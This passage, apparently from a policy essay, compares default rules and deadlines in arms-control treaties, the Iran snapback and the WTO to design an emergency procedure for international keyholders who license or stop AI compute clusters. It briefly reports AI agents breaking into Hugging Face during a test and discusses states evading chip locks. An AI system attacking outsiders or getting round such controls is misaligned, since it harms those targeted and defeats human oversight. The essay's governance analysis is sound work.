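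The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default, so preparations for an inspection stop unless the Executive Council approves it. Approval takes at least 30 votes from the 51-member Council within 96 hours of the request, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Twenty-two members can therefore block an inspection without voting against it. Negotiators called this a "green light" rule and the chemical weapons rule a "red light" one. China wanted test-ban inspections to need a two-thirds majority of 34, the United States wanted a lower number, and they settled on 30 late in the talks.

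Neither treaty lets the accuser or the accused vote. Each threshold is based on the Council's full membership, so excluding a member has the same effect as a vote for the default. If both states sit on the chemical weapons Council, 39 members can vote and 31 must still agree to stop the inspection, so any nine can ensure it goes ahead. If both sit on the test-ban Council, 49 could vote and 30 would have to agree to an inspection, so any 20 could prevent it.

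The test-ban treaty also changes its default from one question to the next.

| Question for the Council | Time limit | Result if it takes no decision | Votes needed for the other result | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: stop a challenge inspection? | 12 hours | Inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 | 11 |
| Test ban: start an inspection? | 96 hours | No inspection | 30 of 51 | 22 |
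| Test ban: end it after the team's progress report? | 72 hours | Inspection continues | 26 of 51 | 26 |
| Test ban: let the team drill? | 72 hours | No drilling | 26 of 51 | 26 |
| Test ban: extend it beyond 60 days? | 72 hours | Inspection ends | 26 of 51 | 26 |
| Test ban: reject the team's advice to end early? | 72 hours | Inspection ends | 34 of 51 | 18 |

The progress report is due within 25 days of approval. If 30 members had voted for an inspection and 21 had not, the 21 would have to win over five more members to end it. A government that had reluctantly let inspectors in could not remove them just by persuading a few friendly members to withhold support.

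The test-ban rules also save time by letting steps overlap. The Director-General must tell the accused state within six hours, and the state then has 72 hours to explain itself. Meanwhile the staff prepare the mission, because the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. If the Council used all of its 96 hours, the inspectors would have two days left to travel.

### Why nobody has used either rule

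No state has ever asked the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban for a challenge inspection. In its first 17 years, the organisation carried out more than 5,000 inspections of other kinds in 86 countries.

The favourable default removes the risk that the Council will refuse, but a government still has to make the accusation. It must name the site and hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how it spies. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will say they have cleared it, and it may demand an inspection in return. The accused state also has time to remove evidence. The Director-General gives it at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival, and the convention's detailed rules then allow it up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site.

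Governments have preferred to accuse each other without requesting challenge inspections. After the nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and invited international experts to take samples in Britain, but did not ask them to inspect anything in Russia. In its published compliance reports, the United States has accused Iran, Russia and Syria of breaking the convention, but it has never requested a challenge inspection of any of them. Its officials may not have known which building to name. The right to request an inspection can still deter states even if nobody uses it, because a state with a hidden stockpile cannot be sure that nobody will ask. This deterrent effect is impossible to measure, but it must be weaker when public accusations regularly lead to no inspection.

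No state can request an inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty yet, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations are already running, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

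If the treaty did enter into force, accusing a state might be easier than under the chemical weapons rules. A request would have to rest on data from the monitoring stations or on other technical information, so the accuser could cite evidence such as seismic readings. But a government would still have to make the request, since neither treaty lets the staff do so. Compute licences have the advantage that the operator has to apply for each one, so the question reaches the keyholders without anyone having to make an accusation.

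### The 30-day clock on Iran

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and provided for ending six earlier resolutions against Iran. Western governments wanted a way to restore those resolutions if Iran broke its promises, but Russia or China would have vetoed a normal proposal to do so.

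The drafters solved this by requiring a vote to continue the relief instead of a vote to end it. Any state that took part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to vote. If no member had proposed a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions would return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

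Diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto" (Sievers and Daws, 2021, *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*). Continuing the relief took nine of 15 votes and no veto, so one permanent member could end it with a veto, and any seven members could end it by withholding their votes.

The reversal also dealt with a problem in ordinary sanctions, which usually last until the Council votes to lift them. One permanent member can block that vote indefinitely. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, argues that the difficulty of undoing a resolution can make members reluctant to pass it at all. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, after which the sanctions relief would become permanent unless the sanctions had already been restored. A government could also withdraw its notification before the 30 days were up. Both provisions probably made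 the arrangement easier for Russia and China to accept.

The United States tried to start the 30-day clock in August 2020, although it had left the deal in May 2018. It argued that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, because leaving the deal had not changed the text. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members told its president that they disagreed, and he put no resolution to a vote. After 30 days the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government acted on it, and Secretary-General Guterres said he could not proceed while the legal position was uncertain. The mechanism was automatic only once it had been started, and the resolution did not say who would settle a dispute about whether it had been.

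Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025, as Reuters' *UN Security Council blocks bid to end Iran sanctions* (2025) reports. They had to act before the October expiry date.

| Day | Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 August | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council |
| 11 | 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, introduces a resolution to continue the relief |
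| 12 | 9 September | Iran and the IAEA sign an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections |
| 22 | 19 September | The resolution fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 29 | 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend resolution 2231 by six months fails by the same count |
| 30 | 27 September | The sanctions return |

Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council, gives the date on which South Korea introduced the resolution. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the relief, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The nine opponents included Britain, France and the United States, but the resolution was five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it. If the same nine had proposed restoring the sanctions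 under the Council's ordinary rules, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

The deadline also put pressure on Iran to negotiate. The three European governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious talks. Iran reached the Cairo agreement 12 days after the notification, and Russia called this serious progress. France's delegate replied that Iran still would not say where about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran renounced the Cairo agreement that November, after the deadline had passed.

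The mechanism produced a formal result on time. The sanctions returned 107 days after the IAEA Board's finding against Iran, and almost a year before the Board referred the case to the Council.

### Sanctions without anyone to monitor them

Russia, China and Iran do not accept that the sanctions returned. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", Russia's representative said after the vote of 26 September, using the diplomats' name for the procedure. The three governments argue in their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) that the Europeans had stopped keeping their side of the deal and so could not invoke the procedure. Iran's Foreign Ministry compares the case with 2020, when it says the Council confirmed that the United States had no standing. The Council held no vote on that question in 2020, and the two cases differ because the Europeans, unlike the United States,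 had never left the deal.

Another dispute is whether the Europeans had to complete the deal's own complaints procedure before the notification. Galbraith calculated that a government following that procedure would need at least 65 days from its first complaint to the return of sanctions. The Europeans had opened it in January 2020, but the participants extended it without a deadline, and it never settled the matter. Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans, since it requires only a notification from a participating state that believes there is serious non-performance.

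In 2025 the UN Secretariat sided with the Europeans and restored the sanctions list, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Its staff had also made the practical decision in 2020, by not acting. Somebody has to announce that a default has taken effect, and the losing side will dispute that person's authority.

Restoring the sanctions took no vote, but monitoring them required the Council's members to agree on a chair for its Iran sanctions committee. By September 2026 they had not agreed on chairs for any of that year's committees. In March the United States, then Council president, tried to act as chair and present the committee's report, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In June, Russia and China opposed holding a meeting on the subject but lost the procedural vote 11 to two.

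They also rejected eight candidates the Secretariat proposed for the panel of experts that would look for violations. On 17 September 2026, 11 members voted to extend the panel's mandate for a year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The mandate ended without the panel ever having members.

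Britain's ambassador said the veto left the sanctions fully binding. But China and Russia, two of Iran's most important partners, say there are no sanctions to enforce. France said it would study other ways of enforcing them, and NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) mentions a possible monitoring team formed by willing governments. Some governments set up such a team for North Korea after Russia ended the UN's expert monitoring there in 2024. That team can publish its findings, but the states it criticises can call it partisan.

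The drafters might have avoided this. Sievers and Daws pointed out in 2020 that resolution 2231 had no explicit provision for what would happen to the committee. The resolution could have made the Council's president the temporary chair and let the Secretary-General appoint experts unless a majority objected. Russia or China might have refused to vote for it on those terms, though in 2015 they accepted a stronger default on the sanctions themselves.

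### How one state stopped the WTO's appeals

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used a reversed default much more often than the Security Council. Under the trade rules before 1995, members had to accept a ruling in a trade dispute by consensus, so the losing government could block it alone. Since then, rulings have taken effect unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject them, so in practice no ruling can fail at this step.

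Some UN sanctions committees have borrowed the idea, adopting a proposal unless the whole committee rejects it, but Sievers and Daws say the practice is not widespread.

The reform kept the old default for one step, the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal. Members still had to agree on each judge by consensus. The body had seven seats and needed three judges for each case. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment, complaining that the judges went beyond their powers, missed their 90-day deadline and finished cases after their terms had expired. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one.

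A government that loses a WTO case can now stop the ruling from ever taking effect by appealing to a court that has no judges, because the WTO cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The reversed default is still in the rules, but a losing government can prevent it from ever applying.

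The European Union, China and other members agreed in 2020 to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. This helps only the governments that joined, and the United States did not. Some of its complaints were reasonable, and other members shared them. But the consensus rule gave it no milder way to press them than blocking the court, and no reason to stop blocking it until it was satisfied.

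### Two defaults for AI chips

Petrie's chips need a fresh licence to keep running, so if keyholders sign by hand, the default is "stop unless renewed". For a "continue unless stopped" rule, each keyholder would need a server that automatically signed its share of every renewal until the keyholder switched it off. The legal default would then be to continue, but the technical default would still be to stop, because a cyberattack or power cut that disabled enough servers would halt the chips.

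If there are five keyholders and any three can produce a licence, a majority decides under both rules when all five respond. If two cannot be reached, the other three must all sign to keep the chips running under "stop unless renewed", so one opponent can stop them. Under "continue unless stopped", all three must switch off their servers to stop the chips, so one supporter of the operator can keep them running. Excluding the accused government's own keyholder has a similar effect, as it does on the treaty councils. Four keyholders would remain, and any two could preserve the default.

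"Stop unless renewed" helps an abuser who wants somebody else's chips to stop. By delaying renewal, a government could harm a rival's economy or extract a concession on an unrelated subject, without accusing anyone or giving a reason beyond needing more time to study the file. If the rule is "continue unless stopped", delay helps an abuser who already has the chips. A leader who had seized power could ask for more evidence, dispute who represents the country and challenge the other keyholders' right to meet, while the cluster kept running.

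| Situation | Who gains from deadlock if chips stop unless renewed | Who gains from deadlock if chips continue unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power | The plotters' opponents, if the plotters hold the data centre; the plotters, if the lawful government relies on it | Whoever holds the data centre, which may be the plotters or a sitting leader |
| Rogue incident | The people whom the AI system might harm next, and the operator's competitors | The operator, whose chips keep earning money |
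| Urgent legitimate request | The user's attackers and rivals | A user who already has a licence; a new applicant still gets nothing |

Neither rule helps a new applicant in an emergency, because the applicant has no licence to continue. That case needs its own default, under which a user approved beforehand receives a one-day licence unless the keyholders refuse within six hours. The chemical weapons rule treats requests for inspection the same way. A group of keyholders large enough to block a decision could then prevent a hospital or power company from being refused, whereas under "stop unless renewed" it could cut one off. The drawback is that an impostor who gets past the identity check also receives a day of compute.

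The argument for "stop unless renewed" for large clusters is that wrongly stopping one is easier to undo than wrongly letting it run. A cluster left idle for a day loses money, but a faction that uses one to take over a country may never give up power. The argument against is that governments already reluctant to be outvoted over their own chips would be even less willing to let one or two rivals halt their data centres. They might buy unlocked chips instead, or try to break the locks.

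The default should probably change when certain events occur. In ordinary times the servers would renew licences automatically. Automatic renewal would stop for the clusters concerned if one of the events in the list proposed earlier for seizures of power occurred, or if an operator reported that its AI system had broken into another company. It would resume only if the keyholders voted for it. The test-ban treaty similarly reverses its default once inspectors are at work, and resolution 2231 did so when a government sent its notification.

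Changing the default shifts the argument to whether the event has happened, as in the dispute over Iran. The rules therefore have to name the person who decides that question, who should not need anyone's consent. The Council's experience in 2020 is also a reason to list in writing which governments and officials can start the countdown, and the date on which each one's right to do so ends.

The scheme should penalize frivolous or abusive alarms, but not honest mistakes. Under the test-ban treaty, a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay the costs, and may lose its right to sit on the Council and, for a time, its right to make more requests. Penalizing a keyholder who acted on evidence that later proved wrong would discourage the warnings the scheme needs.

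A ruler might tighten control too slowly to cause a listed event. To cover this case, automatic renewal could expire, for example every 90 days, unless the keyholders voted to continue it for each country. Leaving the scheme also needs a delay, or a new regime would withdraw on its first day. Six months' notice, which the test-ban treaty requires, would keep a regime's chips under the key during any of the coups described earlier, provided that the regime could not remove the locks.

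A government that wanted to obstruct the scheme might find it easiest to block the appointment of keyholders. If every government had to approve each new keyholder, one of them could withhold approval until the seats emptied one by one, as the United States did at the WTO. Once three of the five seats were vacant, nobody could produce a licence by hand, and every cluster would stop. If automatic servers kept running for the absent keyholders, nobody would be able to stop a cluster. Each keyholder should therefore have a deputy who takes over automatically, and a departing keyholder should keep the key until the successor's key works. Some governments will object to keyholders staying past their terms, as the United States objected when WTO judges did, so the extension should have a limit, after which a named official fills the seat.

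## Building and testing an emergency procedure for compute keys

Researchers have published several plans for international control of AI compute. Most of the plans described here name who would decide but set no deadline for the decision. A procedure that can stop chips within 12 hours of a warning and answer an urgent request within six hours needs to include those deadlines.

### Who would decide under the published plans

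The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put an Executive Council in charge, made up at first of the United States and China. Both would have to agree on any new measure, with no time limit for deciding. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the unanimity rule.

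Officials below the Council could act faster. A technical body could order a pause in training if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour. Its Director-General could change the limits on compute at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A training run above 10^22 operations could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre had both approved it in writing. The inspectors would have no deadline either. If the Council called for a surprise inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site.

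Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, so a pause at an American or Chinese data centre would last only until that country's government objected. Another state could then act alone, because the draft allows "Protective Actions", from sabotage by hackers to military strikes, which the Council would review afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope the treaty's process would take hours or days, so that governments would wait for a ruling before attacking. But the draft gives a government five days just to answer a question about its conduct, which Scher and colleagues accept may be too long.

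The companion website to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a related draft treaty that relies on majority votes. Under *Article III*, a council of 15 states would try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then vote. This is the only plan here that sets a number of hours for a vote, but the 24 hours alone are twice the time a keyholder would have to stop a seizure of power. Ten members would have to be present, so six could prevent a vote by staying away, whereas defeating a proposal at a full meeting would take eight votes against it. The drafters offer the text as an illustration, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes them as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

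Other plans build the decision into the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would begin a large training run only after all parties had approved it cryptographically, but sets no time for the approvals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also sets no time for its central authority's decisions on renewals. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), new rules for the chips could require signatures from every member of a small group of major states. The rules would expire after, for example, three months, and a majority of the group could extend them if its members could not agree on new ones. This would prevent one state from shutting down every data centre by refusing to sign, but it suits quarterly negotiations better than an emergency that needs a decision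 overnight.

According to Windows Central, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed that industrial AI hardware should need up to three signatures a week from international bodies, one of them non-military, to keep running. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not stop one cluster and leave the others on.

A group of more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026 to avoid emergency decisions by having governments make the hard decision once, in advance. Two of them describe this "hardwired pause" in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group add that states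 could jointly govern a few scientific sites that have training chips. The plan would do little against a faction that used an approved model to write propaganda or watch opponents, because the permitted chips could run it.

A US bill would give the decision to a single official. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and they would have to comply "as soon as practicable", according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu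 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Plan | Who decides | Support needed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Both | None set for the Council |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 15 states | Majority of those voting, with ten present | Vote after 24 hours without consensus |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | The parties to a chip agreement | All | None stated for approvals |
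| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | A few major states | All for new rules, a majority to extend old ones | No decision time; rules might last three months |
| Buterin's weekly signatures | International bodies | Up to three signatures | One week between signatures |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One American official | No vote | No decision time set in hours |

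The American bill also shows how the definition of an emergency can go wrong. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast reports that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, but the attack lasted only two. An international trigger should depend on what an AI system did to outsiders, even if its developer called the work a test.

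### How long it takes to collect approvals

Suppose a decision needs k approvals from n keyholders, who answer independently and take t hours on average. The expected wait is

t × (1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−k+1)).

Each term is the average wait for one more reply. With nine people yet to reply, the first reply takes t/9, and the next takes a further t/8 because eight people remain. The formula assumes that someone who has been silent for ten hours is no closer to answering than someone who has just received the question. That is roughly true of people who are asleep or travelling, but less true of people working through a file.

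| Approvals needed, with t = 12 hours | All nine may answer | Two never answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 | 9 hours | 13 hours |
| 7 | 16 hours | 31 hours |

If two of the nine keyholders don't respond, the wait for seven approvals nearly doubles, because all seven of the others must reply, including the slowest. Collecting five approvals from nine keyholders takes nine hours on average, but it would miss a 12-hour deadline about one time in five.

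Pressure makes the real waits longer because governments consult their allies before answering, so keyholders do not answer independently. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a state with several votes would have reason to make its representatives vote as a bloc. If the nine keyholders formed three blocs of three, and each bloc took an average of 12 hours to settle its common answer, five approvals would take an average of 10 hours and seven would take 22. If one bloc refused to answer, five approvals would take 18 hours and seven would be impossible.

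Keyholders might also wait for one another, because nobody wants to be the first to shut down a powerful country's data centre. If five keyholders decided one after another and each took 12 hours, the decision would take 60 hours. They may also all wait for the same intelligence report, or lose contact in the same cyberattack. So the rules should set a time for everyone to vote, and keyholders should vote without seeing one another's votes.

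### The rules of one procedure

The procedure below has nine keyholders, appointed by different governments and international bodies. Large clusters run on 12-hour licences. Normally each keyholder's server signs renewals automatically, and any five signatures produce a licence. Stopping a cluster also takes five votes. If five keyholders vote to stop a cluster and switch off their servers for it, the other four cannot produce a licence, even if they ignore the vote. If a licence took only four signatures, those four could keep the chips running.

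**Who can force a meeting.** Any keyholder, the Secretariat's duty official or any member state's ambassador could call an emergency meeting, which would start within an hour. Ambassadors are included because in a coup a country's ministers may be under arrest while its diplomats abroad are still free to speak. Nobody would have to give a reason in advance. If nobody called a meeting, the keyholders would discuss a warning on their next routine call, held every six hours.

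**A short hold by one official.** The duty official would have three hours from the warning to decide whether to suspend automatic licence renewal for a named cluster. This hold would require evidence from two independent sources, at least one of them outside the government that requested it. To impose it, the official would send each keyholder's server a signed order to stop renewing the licence. Five keyholders would have to override their own servers to defeat the hold. An official from the host country or the accusing country would hand the case to a colleague. The official could lift a hold at any time but could not impose a second one on the same evidence.

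A hold at hour 3 would stop the chips by hour 15 at the latest, since no licence lasts longer than 12 hours. If the official did nothing, the keyholders could still vote by hour 12 to stop the cluster, and the chips would stop by hour 24. Licences longer than 12 hours would remove this second chance. But short licences leave operators little time to repair a broken connection, so they must be able to carry licence files to a site by hand.

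A panel of keyholders would have until hour 12 to confirm the hold. Keyholders from the host country and from any government that asked for the stop could speak but not vote. That would leave seven voters, five of whom would have to agree. The operator would have four hours to reply to the accusation, and the technical staff would report by hour 6 and label any guesses. Voting would open at hour 7. A confirmed stop would last seven days, and extending it would take another five votes.

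No quorum would apply, so an absent keyholder would only fail to support the stop. In the 15-seat draft, absent members can prevent a vote.

Without five votes, the hold would normally lapse at hour 12. But after one of the events listed in advance, such as the suspension of parliament, or after an operator's report that its own system had attacked someone, the cluster would stay off until five keyholders voted to restart it. A legal officer who does not answer to the duty official would certify by hour 6 whether such an event had happened. If the evidence for the event proved unsound, the officer would have to withdraw the certificate, and automatic renewal would resume without a vote.

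Urgent permission would need fewer signatures than an ordinary licence. Users approved beforehand, such as hospitals, would register chips up to a fixed size. In an emergency, three signatures would give them a one-day licence. If three did not arrive within six hours, the servers would sign anyway unless five keyholders had voted to refuse. The number can be low because a day of compute in the wrong hands does limited harm. The chips would have to accept different numbers of signatures for different purposes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes such a rule for updates to a chip's software, and designers could try to apply it to licences. Emergency licences would work only on registered chips, so that three keyholders could not use them to get around a hold on a cluster.

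A large new training run would need seven signatures. Requiring seven would be a poor choice in an emergency, but even the 31 hours in the table above are only about 4% of a 30-day deadline.

| Hours after the warning | Step | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The duty desk records the warning and starts the clock | The clock starts automatically |
| 3 | One official places a hold or records why not | No hold, but the case still goes to the keyholders |
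| 6 | Staff report; legal officer certifies a listed event | No certificate |
| 7 | Operator's reply is due; voting opens | Voting opens without the reply |
| 12 | Five of seven confirm the stop | The hold lapses, or continues if an event is certified |
| 24 | Chips have stopped at the latest | Not applicable |
| 7 days | Five vote to continue the stop | The stop lapses, or continues if an event is certified |

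### Deputies, rehearsals and review

The procedure leaves five hours for voting, from hour 7 to hour 12. If keyholders take 12 hours on average to answer, the chance that five of seven vote in time is about 5%, even if all seven favour the stop. If officers on call answer in two hours on average, the chance is about 98%. Requiring four votes instead of five would help far less than having someone awake with authority to vote.

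Each keyholder would therefore have an officer on call and a deputy in a different city, who would take over if the officer did not respond within 30 minutes. Suppose that one officer in ten cannot be reached at any given time. Without deputies, fewer than five of the seven voters would be available in about one emergency in 39. With deputies who are equally easy to reach, that would happen in about one in 30,000. The second figure assumes that failures are unrelated, but a cyberattack on the telephone network could cut off officers and deputies together. They would need a second means of contact, such as a satellite phone, and written authority from their governments to vote without consulting them first.

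Rehearsals have to show that the deadlines are realistic. If a body met its deadline in 59 drills in a row, it could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than one deadline in 20. Monthly drills would take almost five years to reach 59, so the body should hold one every week. Most could be short and unannounced. The duty desk would call at night, and the keyholders would sign or withhold a licence for a small test cluster whose chips stop without one. The body should also practise restarting the cluster, since an innocent operator would depend on that step.

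Some drills should be false alarms with convincing evidence, to find out whether keyholders ever refuse. If they confirmed every hold, their vote would add nothing to the official's judgement. But drills cannot reproduce the pressure of a real accusation. In 2014 WHO's staff knew how to convene an Ebola committee, but senior officials advised against it because they feared offending governments.

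Reviewers from outside the Secretariat would publish an account within 30 days of each hold. The account would also cover decisions not to act, so the official would have to record reasons for refusing a hold. Reviewers would also check whether anybody had secretly signed a licence during the hold. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a signature is easy to prove, but proving nobody signed would probably take hardware evidence from every device holding the key. Keyholders would therefore have to keep their keys in devices that record each use.

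### Three emergencies, hour by hour

**The host government seizes power.** A president who has lost an election suspends parliament at 10 p.m. and orders the operators of a cluster of 100,000 chips to work for the interior ministry. A foreign keyholder sees the broadcast and calls the duty desk. Two embassies confirm that troops have closed the parliament building. The duty official places a hold at hour 2, and the legal officer certifies at hour 4 that the government has suspended parliament.

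The chips stop when their licence runs out, between hour 2 and hour 14 and at hour 8 on average. The president's ambassador replies that the suspension is lawful. When voting ends at hour 12, four of the seven keyholders support the stop and three want more evidence. The certificate keeps the cluster off even though the stop is one vote short of the number required.

In South Korea in 2024, the president lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. A hold at hour 2 would have had about a one in three chance of stopping the chips before martial law ended. In the Soviet coup of 1991, which lasted three days, a hold would have stopped them with time to spare. But if South Korea's president had weakened parliament over several months without suspending it, there would have been no certificate, and the three doubters could have let the hold lapse at hour 12.

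In a false alarm scenario, a bank reports that AI agents are breaking into its systems from a cluster in a rival country. The bank's government asks for a stop and passes on its intelligence service's findings, and a private security firm agrees. The official places a hold at hour 3. The licence has four hours left, so the chips stop at hour 7. That same hour, the operator sends records showing that the traffic did not come from its machines. The staff discover that the intelligence service and the security firm had both relied on the bank's log, which an intruder had altered. At hour 10 the official lifts the hold, and the servers renew the licence.

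The cluster has been idle for three hours, which costs about $600,000 if each chip costs $2 an hour. If nobody had found the mistake, the hold would have lapsed at hour 12. On average, a false hold that runs from hour 3 to hour 12 leaves the chips idle for 3.4 hours, and in a quarter of cases the licence outlasts the hold and nothing stops. Fifty such false alarms at clusters of this size would cost about $34 million, as much as leaving one cluster idle for a week. The operator would have a fair claim to compensation, since it did nothing wrong. The two-source rule failed because nobody asked where the second source got its information, so the official's form should include that question.

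**An urgent legitimate request.** At 2 a.m. attackers break into a power company's network and cut its main connection. The company needs 2,000 registered chips to find the intrusion, but their licence has run out. It sends its request by satellite. The duty desk calls back on a number it has on file and confirms the request within half an hour. If officers answer in two hours on average, three signatures arrive about 45 minutes after that confirmation. On a normal night, the company has its licence within two hours.

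If fewer than three officers answer, the servers sign at hour 6. The request is too long to read out over the phone, because in Petrie's design each chip has thousands of security blocks and each block produces its own random number. For 2,000 chips that is at least two million numbers, which still fit on a small storage device. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, any channel can deliver a licence, so a courier could replace the satellite.

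An unregistered company would need five signatures from people who had never heard of it, and it could not rely on a default. The body would have to keep the register up to date and invite small countries to use it. Otherwise, emergency permission would go mainly to users in the countries that designed the scheme.

### A host state that ignores the body

The keyholders have no police, and the state where the chips are located controls the building, the staff and the electricity. But a government that ignores an order to stop still lacks a new licence, so it has to break the locks to keep using the chips. The keyholders need the locks to hold only until the struggle for power is over.

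It is uncertain how long the locks would hold. Ansari found that the gap between the protection in today's commercial hardware and the protection needed against a state with physical access to the chips "remains substantial but is narrowing". A state with years to prepare could secretly find a way round the locks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that such a state could then block improvements to everybody else's locks and become the only one not bound by the rules. It could also report chips as lost in transit and move them to a hidden site, although the keyholders could refuse licences for missing chips.

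The procedure is most useful against a faction that seizes power overnight, because the faction inherits locks it has had little chance to study. It is least useful against an established government that has long planned to escape them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a state that makes its own chips could escape gradually by producing chips without locks.

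Governments could place important clusters in third countries, which Scher and colleagues mention as a way to deter states from leaving a treaty. The president in the example above could not then seize the clusters, but the country that housed them could. Scher and colleagues would require a state that wanted to leave to give 12 months' notice, and to give up or permanently disable its large clusters during that time. They cite North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a reason to doubt that penalties alone would keep a determined state in a treaty.

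### A stop power turned on rivals

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the stop power in the American bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to end an emergency. He was discussing one government's power over its own companies, and rival governments have even more reason to misuse such a power. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a coalition with enough votes could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or press a leading AI state to share its technology.

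Governments can already cut off foreign users of AI without an international key. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Persuasion, reports that the United States used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in 2026, and that the company had to disable both. A shared key would reduce this danger only if states gave up some of their own means of cutting people off; otherwise it would add another.

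Two of the published ideas would make it much harder to single out a rival, but neither would work against a seizure of power. Under Buterin's plan, the bodies could stop a hostile faction's cluster only by stopping every industrial AI chip in the world, including those of the people resisting the faction. They would probably never do so for one country's coup. Under the other, from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a user would need a licence from only one of several major states, so the user's chips would stop only if all of those states withheld one. A major state whose leader had seized power could license itself.

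This procedure keeps the ability to stop one cluster at the risk of some abuse. A corrupt duty official acting alone could keep an innocent cluster idle for at most nine hours, from hour 3 to hour 12, and only once on the same evidence. To keep it off longer without a vote, plotters would need the duty official, the legal officer and three voting keyholders. Deadlines don't protect against five hostile keyholders, who could renew a stop every week for years. The only defence is the choice of keyholders, so no alliance should be able to appoint five of the nine.

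A minimum amount of compute that nobody can switch off would limit the damage further. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that small clusters could always compute freely, and that chips could always run certain approved models. This would protect ordinary users, but it would probably be hard to build into early versions of the hardware. Plotters would also get the same minimum, which might be enough for a faction that only needed an approved model to monitor its opponents.

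### Slowness as a protection against misuse

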